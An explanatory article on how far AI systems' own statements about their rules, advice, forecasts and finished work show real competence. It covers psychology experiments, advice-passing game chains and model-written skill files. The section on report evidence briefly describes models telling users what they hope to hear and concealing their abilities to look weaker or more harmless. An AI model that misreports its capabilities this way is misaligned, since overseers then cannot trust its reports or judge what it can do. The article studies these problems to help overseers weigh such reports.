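# Natural-language reports of learned knowledge as evidence of machine learning systems' competence

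## What a report of learned knowledge is, and what it could show

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program acquires an ability from examples or from trial and error, without a programmer writing out the rules. For most of the field's history, people could tell what a program had learned only from what it did. If a chess program improved by playing against itself, anyone who wanted to know why had to study its games. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce ordinary language, so a user can also ask them how they do a task, whether they could manage a harder one, or how yesterday's job went. The answer is a report, which here means a system's statement in ordinary language about what it has learned, can do, would do or has done.

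Reports matter most to an overseer, the person or system that must decide how much to rely on a model. Thorough testing is slow and expensive, and some tasks are hard to test in advance. Asking the model is quick and costs almost nothing, but it is hard to judge how reliable the answer is, and the way a model acquires its knowledge gives some reason for doubt.

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers after each batch to make later predictions slightly better. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards, such as worked medical cases or programming exercises that earn a point when the program runs. A model can also learn from its context, the text in front of it when it answers, without any change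 to its numbers. That text may include instructions, examples, the results of its earlier attempts, or notes from a previous session. Learning from context has become more important with the spread of agents, systems that act, observe the effect and adapt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes such an agent as a model and a harness, the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of the job.

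None of these routes guarantees that a model can state what it has acquired. Training on programming exercises rewards programs that run, not true descriptions of how the model writes them, and a model can get better at programming without getting better at describing how it does so. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that part of these models' behaviour is driven by internal representations, which are states that carry information about something and that the system uses. He adds that such states need not be open to introspection, and his standard examples from biology, such as an animal's cognitive map, are unconscious. Notes seem easier to report because they are already in words, but a model may repeat a note without acting on it.

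### Four kinds of report

Some reports state a rule or policy. For example, a bank fine-tunes a model on past loan decisions and asks how it decides. If the model answers, "I turn down applicants whose debts exceed half their income," the bank can compare that rule with the model's decisions. Other reports give advice to a successor. After twenty attempts at a game, an agent might tell the next player to keep the key from the first room because the guard comes back. A natural way to test this advice is to see whether the next player does better with it than without it.

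An agent can forecast its own success before it starts work, for example by putting its chance of repairing a fault at 70%. One forecast is weak evidence, but a few hundred compared with their outcomes can be much more informative. The last kind of report is an account of work already done, such as a closing message that the login page now works and all the tests pass. An overseer can check this message against the action log, the record of the agent's steps that the surrounding software keeps. Because the account covers a single job, even an honest one is only indirect evidence of what the agent could do in future.

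### Competence and performance

Linguists and philosophers distinguish competence, the underlying ability to do a kind of task, from performance, which is what happens on a given attempt. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky and applies it to language models. A person who knows the grammar of a language still garbles sentences when tired or distracted. A model may likewise fail despite having the competence, because the task also requires something else or because another process inside the model interferes.

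Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a question that language models became notorious for getting wrong, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Before a model receives any text, software cuts it into chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a fault of perception, which is weak evidence about the model's ability to reason. Success can also mislead. They imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, perhaps because the tutor reuses questions and the student has memorised the answers.

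Reporting is itself a task, and a model that can describe its method may still do so badly on one occasion because the question was vague or the requested format was awkward. An overseer who hears a poor explanation therefore learns how one attempt went, which is only indirect evidence of whether the model can describe its method.

### When a report counts as evidence

A report is evidence of competence only if a competent system is more likely to give it than an incompetent one. This is easy to forget when reading a fluent explanation, so the following example illustrates it with invented numbers.

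Suppose that an overseer has 200 systems, of which 100 can repair a certain kind of database and 100 cannot. The overseer asks each system to explain how to make the repair. Of the systems that can make it, 90 explain it correctly. So do 80 of those that cannot, because the procedure is in every manual. A correct explanation therefore raises the probability that a system can make the repair from a prior probability of 50% to 90 out of 170, or about 53%.

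Now suppose that only 20 of the unable systems could have produced the account, perhaps because the question concerned a quirk of this database that shows up only during a successful repair. Then 90 of the 110 correct accounts come from able systems, and the probability that a system giving a correct account is able rises to about 82%. It rises because fewer unable systems can produce the account, while able systems produce it as often as before.

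The odds that a system is able, given its report, equal the odds before the report multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the report from an able system divided by its chance from an unable one. In the example, the ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, for the manual and 90/20, or 4.5, for the quirk. The result also depends on the prior odds. If only one system in ten were able, a ratio of 4.5 would raise the overseer's probability to only about 33%. A wrong account lowers the probability. With the quirk question and even prior odds, it would fall from 50% to about 11%.

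Much of the practical work is therefore to work out how a system could give the right answer without having the ability, or without knowing anything about itself. It could draw on textbook knowledge, since pretraining data includes manuals, or on general knowledge of AI systems. "I sometimes invent references" has been true of so many models that a model can write it without using any information about itself, and much of what models say about their own behaviour is generic in this way. A model that has the log of a job it has done in its context can also summarise that log as any other reader could. The summary may be accurate and useful, but it shows no knowledge of the model's own abilities beyond what the log contains.

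An able system can also give a bad report. It may have no access to its own process. Models have explained a sum by the carrying method that schools teach when they had computed it another way. A system may also have the knowledge but word it poorly. Training on human approval can lead it to give whatever answer the user seems to hope for. It may also conceal what it can do, if its training has favoured appearing weaker or more harmless than it is. All of these reduce the share of able systems that give a correct account, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Textbook knowledge also lowers the ratio, by raising the share of systems without the ability that give a correct account.

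### Correlation, calibration and discrimination

Studies of reports use correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 they rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 a straight-line fit doesn't help predict one from the other, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Correlation ignores the general level, so an agent's forecasts can correlate perfectly with its true chances even if they are all 30 points too high.

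Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the jobs it gives a 70% chance of success will succeed. Discrimination is how well stated probabilities separate successes from failures, whatever their average. A common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%.

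An agent can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. One that estimates a 70% chance of success before every job, and succeeds on 70% of them, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Another estimates 95% before each job it will complete and 90% before each job it will fail. If it fails half the time, its calibration is very poor, but an overseer who had learned to interpret the estimates could identify every failure in advance. Calibration is probably more useful for planning a budget, and discrimination for deciding which jobs a person should check. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". They find researchers divided, with some crediting language models with something like self-monitoring and others concluding that the models' confidence is still a poor guide to their accuracy.

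### What people can say about their own minds

Psychologists were arguing about the value of such reports long before language models existed. The best-known case for pessimism is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by who thought they were taking part in a consumer survey compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a later answer. "Ocean" and "moon", for instance, were meant to make "Tide" come to mind as a detergent. These pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs, but they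 explained their answers by the fame of the brand or by what their mothers used.

They also revisited an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds the person had tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint.

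Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour usually judge what would plausibly cause such behaviour, rather than consult a memory of what went on in their heads. If so, their reports will often be right, because the real cause is often a plausible one, and this accuracy is not evidence of introspection. Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. They had women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, and varied five facts in it, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how far each fact had swayed each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would sway someone.

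On intelligence, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the facts, but the observers' accounts correlated 0.98, so the readers' accuracy need not reflect self-knowledge. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer can produce from a general description. Researchers who study language models apply the same idea when they use a generic control, which is a question about AI systems in general asked alongside the question about the model itself.

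The evidence has weaknesses, several of which they conceded. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some participants may have denied a silly-sounding influence to avoid looking foolish. Critics soon reanalysed the job-applicant data, objected to the statistical tests, and concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning. The proposed standard concerns what would count as evidence, so it does not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

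Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered with a theory of when reports are sound. People can report what they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can mention the intermediate product, 315, because they attended to it. The same person cannot say how they got 7 from 3 plus 4, because the answer came straight from long-term memory without intermediate steps. On this account, the false reports in the earlier research arose because people were asked about things they had never attended to and had to infer the answers. An expert may be able to report less than a beginner, because well-practiced steps no longer pass through short-term memory.

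The strength of a verbal report also depends on how the question is asked. A yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weak evidence, because someone could easily say yes without remembering anything. A false report is much harder to explain when the person mentions X unprompted and X fits the other traces of the solution. This is the likelihood-ratio argument in a psychologist's terms. Ericsson and Simon treated verbal reports as data to be explained, like reaction times or eye movements, and claimed no special authority for them. Their theory is about human memory. How much of it applies to language models is an open question, because a model's written steps may not be related to its computation in the way a person's reports are related to memory.

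Expertise without words was the subject of Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. One of their tasks put people in charge of a simulated sugar factory, where they chose the size of the workforce and tried to hold output at a target. The rule, as Buchner, Funke and Berry set it out in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (1995), was

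P<sub>t</sub> = 2W<sub>t</sub> − P<sub>t−1</sub>

where P is output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, and both run from 1 to 12. If the last output was 5,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers, the next is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two thirds of the turns a random element shifts the result by one step. The same workforce gives different output depending on what came before, so nobody can succeed by finding one good number and typing it in from any starting point.

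Practice made people better at running the system but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control of the system, unless they also talked aloud as they worked. Dienes and Berry (1997), who review this research in *Implicit learning*, report that many participants left the question about their method blank or protested that they could not put it into words. An overseer who judges competence by people's explanations may therefore underrate those who learned by practice and overrate those who were only told how the system works.

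The original data contained weak evidence that people who controlled the factory better answered questions about it less accurately, which some psychologists took as a sign of two competing modes of learning. Nine of the ten correlations were negative, but only one of them and their average were significantly so. Buchner and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that people who quickly reach the target and stay there see less of the factory and so can answer fewer questions about the rest of it. In their first experiment, with 38 students, those who met more of the factory's possible transitions spent less time on target in the second block of trials (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). A second experiment only partly supported this explanation. Students who had to hit a new target in each block saw more of the factory, but they answered fewer questions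 correctly than students with one fixed target.

How people had learned also affected what they could report. The studies that Dienes and Berry review suggest that many managers had stored particular situations and the responses that worked in them. They did well on questions about situations from their own sessions and poorly on invented ones, so they had no general rule to report. Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, used Berry and Broadbent's other task, in which people steer the friendliness of a simulated person. Participants who were told to look for the pattern, rather than aim at a particular level of friendliness, became able to state the rule.

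Confidence varied in a similar way in a 1992 study by Chan, also described in Dienes and Berry's review. Two groups learned to recognise strings of symbols that obeyed hidden rules, and became equally accurate. But people who had searched for rules knew better when to trust their answers: their confidence correlated 0.54 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for people who had simply memorised examples.

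Questionnaires and confidence ratings don't show whether a report would be useful to somebody else. Stanley and colleagues tested this in 1989, in an experiment that Dienes and Berry describe. After every ten trials with the sugar factory or the simulated person, learners gave complete instructions for the task, and partners had to follow transcripts of them. The instructions helped, but only those given about four blocks of trials after the learner's own performance had improved. Someone judging the learners by their instructions would therefore have noticed their progress about forty trials late.

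## Game experiments in which one player writes advice for the next

In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, each learner wrote instructions for a partner, who did not pass any on. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had readers write messages too in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. They recruited 80 people online and arranged them in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives in each, and after every game left a message about it for the next person in the chain.

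The games resemble early Atari titles. The player steers a coloured square among other coloured squares, and the instructions mention only the arrow keys and, for some games, the space bar. The player has to discover what each colour does and how to win. In Zelda, the player must pick up a key and carry it to a goal while avoiding monsters that kill on contact. In Avoid George, a roaming square turns green squares purple. The player can turn them back, and wins if at least one is still green after about twenty seconds. Each game has four to six levels, which have the same rules and tend to get harder.

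When players finished a game, the text box already held the message they had received, and they could add to it, cut it or leave it unchanged. They could earn a bonus of up to two dollars, based partly on their own results and partly on the next reader's, so they had a reason to write helpful messages.

The first players, who had no message to read, completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. On average, each later generation completed 1.52 more levels than the one before (standard error 0.42), which adds up to roughly ten extra levels by the eighth player. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level.

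Tessler and colleagues then compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player, after roughly the same number of lives. For each game they also computed the area under the learning curve, which is larger when players get far and get there early. Across games, the areas for chains and individuals correlated at 0.87, so games that were hard for one group tended to be hard for the other. The evidence that the two groups did equally well comes from the curves themselves, because a correlation does not measure whether one group did better overall. The comparison is only approximate because lone players resumed at the level where they had died, while each new member of a chain started from the first level, and people with unlimited lives may experiment more freely.

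### What the messages revealed about their writers

Tessler and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to sort almost 4,000 sentences from the messages by content. Its labels were right for 78.5% of the sentences that people had also labelled. Some sentences gave a concrete rule of the game ("You cannot move purple blocks") or a concrete tactic ("Try to get the yellow block"). Others gave general strategy, such as not getting boxed in. In a few, the writer admitted ignorance or described what had happened to them ("Not sure, was unsuccessful").

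After controlling for position in the chain, players who got further in a game were more likely to write concrete rules and tactics, and less likely to write statements of ignorance. The effects, in log-odds, were 0.77 for rules, 1.33 for tactics and −2.31 for ignorance. The estimate for rules is the least secure because its interval, 0.04 to 1.54, barely excludes zero. The messages therefore carried some information about how well their writers had played.

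A second analysis examined which types of sentence helped the next player. Concrete rules and tactics had the largest effects, general strategy had a smaller one, and message length made no difference after controlling for sentence type. Statements of ignorance had no clear effect. A message like "Not sure, was unsuccessful" is therefore no use to the next player, but it gives an overseer good evidence about the person who wrote it.

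The shared document makes the messages harder to use as evidence about any one writer. In some chains, a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had beaten completely, and the next player then mastered it again. The researchers attributed these swings mostly to differences in video-game skill, especially with the keyboard. The chain recovered because the good message was still in the document after the weak player's turn, so judging that player by the message would have badly overrated them. A player's edits are better evidence than the finished text, and stronger players made more edits, both additions and deletions.

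Other research suggests that good players do not always give good advice. *Tips From the Top*, in *Psychological Science*, reports a series of studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best performers helped no more than advice from anyone else. The best performers wrote more advice, and readers, who did not know their advisers' scores, apparently thought that more advice was better advice. *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, adds that the research tested only short-term benefits, and that players of one of the games, Word Scramble, might have gained from the longer advice with more time to absorb it. The kind of game may also matter. Someone who unscrambles words already knows the rules, and a large vocabulary is hard to pass on in a note. In the games that Tessler and colleagues used, one sentence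 about a deadly colour can keep the next player from losing a life.

### An agent that plans and advises from the same rules

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an artificial player for games of this kind. It learns from its own play and from written advice, and it writes advice for others. Its design is called theory-based because the agent represents what it has learned as an explicit theory of the game. This theory is a short program that lists what type of object each colour is, what happens when two colours collide, what earns points, and what wins or loses. The agent can run the program to simulate the game before it moves.

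The agent weighs theories with Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a candidate theory, E is the agent's experience of the game, and L is the message it has received. The left-hand side is the probability of T given E and L. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent only needs to compare theories, so it can calculate the products on the right and rescale them to add up to one.

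P(T) is the prior, the theory's probability before any evidence. It favours theories with fewer rules. For example, any two kinds of object have only a 25% chance of affecting each other, and there is a 10% chance that destroying a given kind of object counts towards winning or losing.

P(E | T) measures how well the theory accounts for what the agent has seen. The agent resets its simulation to an earlier moment, repeats the action it took, and counts how often the observed event happens in 20 runs. If a yellow square moved left in the game, and it moves left in 5 of the 20 simulated runs, that event gets a probability of 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities of all the events gives the likelihood of the whole experience.

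P(L | T) is the chance that someone who believed the theory would have written this message. The researchers estimated it with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024. They gave it a plain description of the theory, asked it for advice to a future player, and measured the probability it assigned to the exact words of the message. This is a crude way to model human writers, but the method depends only on whether the message is more probable under one theory than under another.

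Even a game with five kinds of object allows more than 10<sup>20</sup> theories, so the agent keeps a working set of 20. It repeatedly replaces weak theories with copies of strong ones and tries changing one rule at a time. It always keeps a change that makes a theory more probable, and half the time keeps one that makes it half as probable, which helps it avoid settling on a theory too early. The language model also suggests changes by reading the message and answering multiple-choice questions, such as what happens when the player touches a yellow object.

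### "Yellow kills you"

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new player receives the message "yellow kills you" before touching anything yellow. Two theories differ only in whether yellow kills the player on contact or is harmless. Most pairs of objects do nothing to each other, so the prior gives 90% to the theory that yellow is harmless and 10% to the theory that it kills. Both fit the player's experience equally well so far, so P(E | T) cancels out.

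Suppose the language model would write this message with probability 0.02 if yellow were deadly and 0.001 if it were harmless. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 for the deadly theory and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for the harmless one. After rescaling, the probability that yellow is deadly has risen from 10% to about 69%, without the agent losing a life. If the agent later touches yellow and survives, the simulations under the deadly theory will all end in a death that did not happen, and the probability of that theory will drop sharply whatever the message said.

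This calculation assumes that the writer knew the rules. Colas and colleagues say so in their conference slides, where they explain that a full treatment would infer the writer's beliefs from the message, the writer's experience from those beliefs, and the game from that experience. They simplified by assuming that the writer's theory is correct. An overseer can't assume this, because the overseer is trying to find out whether the writer is competent.

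Doubt about the writer makes the message much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the writer was guessing, and that a guesser would produce this message with probability 0.005 whether or not yellow is deadly. The message then has a probability of 0.0125 if yellow is deadly and 0.003 if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 4, and the probability that yellow is deadly reaches only 32%.

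The agent plans with the most probable of its 20 theories. It looks for collisions that should bring it closer to winning, and for collisions where its theories predict different outcomes, since it will learn most from those. To give advice, it passes the same theory to the same language model and asks for a message. In one game the player needs white blocks to get past green ones. A human player advised others to "eat the white tiles", and the agent's message added that each green block destroyed uses up a white one.

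### Advice between people and agents

Colas and colleagues had 120 people each play five of ten games. A third of them learned from play alone, a third also read a message from an earlier human player, and a third also read one from the agent. Participants had 15 lives to complete the four levels of each game, but the paper's comparison of how people and agents learn without advice uses a budget of ten lives. Within that budget, median human performance was enough to solve nine of the ten games, and the agent solved all ten.

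Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. To compare all the pairings, the researchers used a score between 0 and 1 that rewards completing levels and completing them early. The table gives the uplift, the change in a reader's performance caused by a report. The comparison is with similar players who had no advice, because a player can learn a game for the first time only once.

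| Reader | Uplift from human advice | Uplift from the agent's advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Agent | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All four gains are statistically significant. People did slightly better with the agent's advice than with human advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The agent did clearly better with agent-written advice than with human advice. Human messages contained remarks it could not use, such as a comparison of an orange square to the Terminator or a suggestion to take time to look for safe patterns.

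Colas and colleagues tested whether the problem was what people knew or how they put it by having the agent write advice based on recordings of human play. Other agents learned much more from these messages than from the players' own. The researchers conclude that the difference lies in communication style. That is probably most of the explanation, but the agent may also have known more than the players, because it could work out rules they had missed from the same experience.

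The researchers checked the human messages by hand and found that 88% contained information about how the game worked, 74% about how to lose and 64% about how to win. Errors appeared in 11% of the messages. For instance, one player of a game called Relational told others to push the blue blocks into the orange ones, when the blue blocks had to touch yellow ones. In four of the games, players who had read a correct warning about a danger died from it 37% to 67% less often.

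A false warning was harmful because it kept its readers from testing it. In Avoid George, one message wrongly described the green squares as dangerous. The person and the agent who received it avoided green for their first three attempts, while other players touched green squares about five times on average in the same period. This is only one message, but the Bayesian update explains why such an error can last. Touching green once would have refuted the warning, but a reader who believed it had no reason to do so.

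### Skills that words did not carry

Advice helped people least in games that depend on quick reactions, such as Aliens, Missile Command and Plaque Attack, where players shoot or intercept moving targets. A reader can know what to do and still press the key too late, so in these games a good explanation is weak evidence that its writer can play, and a reader's failure is weak evidence that the explanation was bad. Verbal instruction alone had also failed to improve people's control of the simulated sugar factory.

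Colas and colleagues repeated the chain experiment with ten generations of agents, each with two lives. Performance rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, but in Plaque Attack and Relational a later generation sometimes did worse than an earlier one. In Relational, one wrong push can make a level impossible even for a player who knows every rule. In Plaque Attack, players can survive either by destroying the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. If a message described only one of these strategies, its readers were less likely to try the other.

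Strategies can also spread without words. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, gave 1,155 people a puzzle in which they chose ten moves through a network of rewards and penalties. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. In all-human groups, only one of 600 participants discovered it. A simple learning program found it within minutes of training, and people learned it by watching and copying recorded moves. In 9 of the 15 groups that had started with machine players, the strategy survived through four generations of people.

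The program could not describe anything, so it passed on its competence without a report. When participants wrote down how they had approached the task, only about 30% to 50% in each generation of these groups mentioned accepting losses. Some of the others may have used the strategy without being able to state it, but the figure doesn't show whether they did, because some participants never learned it. Participants also knew that the next generation would not see what they wrote, so they had little reason to be thorough.

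### What a reader's gain measures

Uplift depends on the reader as well as the writer, so it does not measure the writer's understanding of a game alone. If it mainly reflected the quality of a message, the messages that helped people most in the experiments by Colas and colleagues should also have helped the agent most. The correlations between the two gains were positive but small, between 0.16 and 0.24. When the researchers removed the part of the agent that uses messages to suggest new rules, its score fell by 0.058 and its lead over an agent without advice shrank to 0.030. That part therefore accounted for about two thirds of the agent's benefit from the messages.

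Uplift depends just as much on the task. In a game that readers would master anyway, even perfect advice produces no uplift, and in a game of reflexes it produces little. Improvement along a chain also doesn't prove that anyone in it understands the task. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, describes cases in which people improved solutions over generations just by copying whatever had succeeded, without an accurate idea of why it worked. To learn about the writer from uplift, an overseer would need to compare several writers with the same readers and task, and would still have to check the messages for inherited text.

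### Advice without a built-in link to play

The theory-based agent's advice reflects its ability by design. The rules in its messages come from the theory it plans with, so a mistake in the theory is likely to affect both its advice and its play. But the language model can leave out or garble a rule, and one of the published messages, about Plaque Attack, breaks off in mid-sentence. The advice also covers only the rules, not the agent's skill at planning. If two agents had the same theory, but one searched ahead for good moves and the other moved at random, they would give the same advice.

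Llama 3.1 70B wrote this advice, but it could hardly play the games itself. Colas and colleagues tested it as a player, with a scratchpad for notes and instructions to reason before each move. It never completed more than one level of a game, and in seven of the ten games it usually completed none. Human advice did not significantly improve its play. But when the agent gave it a correct theory, its advice helped people as much as advice from other people did. A reader judging the language model by that advice would have credited it with a skill that belonged to another part of the system.

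Its failure as a player is weak evidence about current models. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reason to Play* that the model tested predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The team tested eight newer reasoning models on twelve games of the same family and kept the full history of play in each model's context. The models completed between 11% and 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people, and most discovered how to win a new level about as quickly as people did. Avoid George and Plaque Attack were still hard for all of them.

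The models' written reasoning did not always match their play. After winning a level, some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route move for move, even when their reasoning had described a shorter one. Larger models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did. Nothing in an ordinary language model's design forces it to act on a correct statement it has written about a game.

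Until recently it was unclear whether language models could build on each other's discoveries. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, thought that a model would need to recognise what was new in its own solution and explain it, which might be beyond the architectures of the time. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, has since adapted the chain experiment to six recent language models. The games are 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the player has to set two dials to match a pattern of lamps and press two buttons in the right order before time runs out. Each agent in a chain of eight plays one life, scores up to five marks, and leaves a note of at most 300 characters. Liu compares the chains with a single agent that plays eight lives and remembers all of them.

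The chains learned more slowly than the single agents. After eight generations, they performed as well as a single agent did after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, depending on the model. The chains lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agents gained from experience. Models that learned more did not always lose less. GPT-6-luna learned the least of the six models and lost 30%, while GPT-5.6-luna learned more and lost 48%. Liu concludes that learning from experience and passing on what was learned are separate abilities.

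This result is less encouraging than the one for human chains, but the tasks differ. The people in the earlier experiment all played the same levels, so they could pass on routes as well as rules. In Liu's worlds the layout changes with every life, and many rules take more than one life to work out. Liu let only one model revise the old note, as the human players could, and it made little difference.

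Each world has a fixed list of rules, so Liu could also grade the notes. By the fifth life, notes from GPT-6.1-sol, one of the two strongest models, correctly stated about half of the rules, and they improved no further. Lack of space was not the main reason, since the designer of each world had fitted all its rules into 300 characters. When Liu let the writers consult a full record of every earlier life, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two strongest models on the worlds with the largest losses. The writers had therefore mostly lacked the evidence to work out the missing rules, and to that extent a rule's absence from a note was a fair sign that the writer did not know it.

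The score rose by a further 0.72 to 0.92 marks out of five when the next player received the full record instead of a note based on it. The same model could therefore get more from the evidence when it played than its note passed on. An overseer who judged these models by their notes alone would have underestimated how well they could play. This matters for skill files, which are instructions that agents write from past attempts.

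## Written instructions that agents distil from their own experience

A skill file is like the notes that players left in the game experiments, but longer. It is usually a page or two, and an agent can consult it when starting a new task. Anthropic introduced a common format for these files in 2025. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million of them in public repositories and marketplaces. Good files take people a long time to write, so developers increasingly have models write them from logs of an agent's earlier attempts. A file made this way is a report of what a system has learned, and an overseer can read it before any agent uses it.

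### From attempts to instructions

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, used a simple procedure so that differences between files would reflect the models that wrote them. An agent first attempts a set of practice tasks, while software records each step and whether the attempt succeeded. The writer, which may be the same model or a different one, reads each log separately and extracts up to three patterns. These describe what other agents should do if the attempt succeeded, or what they should avoid if it failed. The writer must leave out task-specific details, such as file names and error messages.

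The writer then merges the patterns in groups of ten, combining those that overlap and dropping vague ones, and repeats this until a single set remains. It turns that set into a file of at most 3,000 characters. Suppose an agent fails several spreadsheet tasks because it deletes rows from the top down. Each deletion moves the rows below it up, so the next deletion removes the wrong row. The writer draws a slightly different warning from each log, and merging reduces these to one instruction: delete from the bottom up. The software adds the file to the agent's instructions before a new set of tasks in the same domain, with a note that the advice is optional.

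The uplift from a file is the agent's score on the new tasks with the file minus its score without it, in percentage points. Unlike the players in the game experiments, a language model can start the same task afresh with and without the file, so each reader can be compared with itself.

The same uplift can come from very different changes. *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes repairs, tasks that the agent completes only with the file, from regressions, tasks that it completes only without the file. Uplift is the number of repairs minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of tasks. In 100 tasks, 5 repairs and no regressions give an uplift of 5 points, and so do 12 repairs and 7 regressions. An overseer would probably want to know about the 7 regressions.

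### Good performers and good writers

Huang and colleagues tested six models as readers, two each from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The tasks came from five domains: doing household chores in a simulated home, editing spreadsheets, fixing bugs in real software, answering questions by web search, and calling software tools. Five of the models also served as writers, but the sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, could not reliably follow the writing procedure.

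This gave 150 combinations of writer, reader and domain, and the researchers averaged three runs of each. The files raised the reader's score in 75% of the combinations and lowered it in 25%. The average gain was about 2.3 points. Files lowered scores in 13% of the combinations for spreadsheets, 13% for software repair and 47% for household chores.

The spreadsheet results for GPT-5.4 show that a writer's own performance can be a poor guide to the quality of its files. All five writers worked from the same logs of GPT-5.4's attempts. The table's last column averages each writer's results over all six readers, with each reader using files based on that reader's own logs.

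| Writer | Writer's own score without a file | GPT-5.4's uplift from the writer's file | Average uplift over six readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.3% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 35.8% | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.8% | 6.3 | 3.3 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest score without a file, but it ranked last as a writer of files, and its own file helped it least. It completed 41.5% of the tasks with that file and 51.8% with the file from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a much weaker performer. An appendix to the paper gives Gemini-3.1-Pro a slightly higher score without a file, 37.5%, so the two strongest performers were probably about level.

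In the other domains, the best performer ranked first as a writer of instructions for household chores, third for software repair, and last for web search and tool calling, though the margin for tool calling was tiny. Five writers per domain are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results give an overseer no reason to assume that the best performer writes the best instructions.

The rankings also depend on the software around the model. In a smaller spreadsheet test with two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the average uplift was only 0.4 points, and GPT-5.4 was the best of three writers. Its poor results in the main experiment may therefore be partly due to the set-up there.

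The files suggest one reason for the gap. GPT-5.4 often answered by writing a formula into a cell, but nothing in the test environment calculated the formula, so the cell might not contain the required value. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's file described this problem and included an instruction to calculate the value in Python and write the result. The advice in GPT-5.4's own file, to establish exactly what the task required and choose the simplest method that fitted, was sensible but would not have prevented the error.

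After studying the logs, Huang and colleagues concluded that the files gave GPT-5.4 no new ability, but made it choose a more reliable method more often. The files led Qwen3.5-9B towards methods that preserve a workbook's structure, but it made more mistakes in carrying them out. Correct advice can therefore hurt the performance of a model that lacks the skill to follow it.

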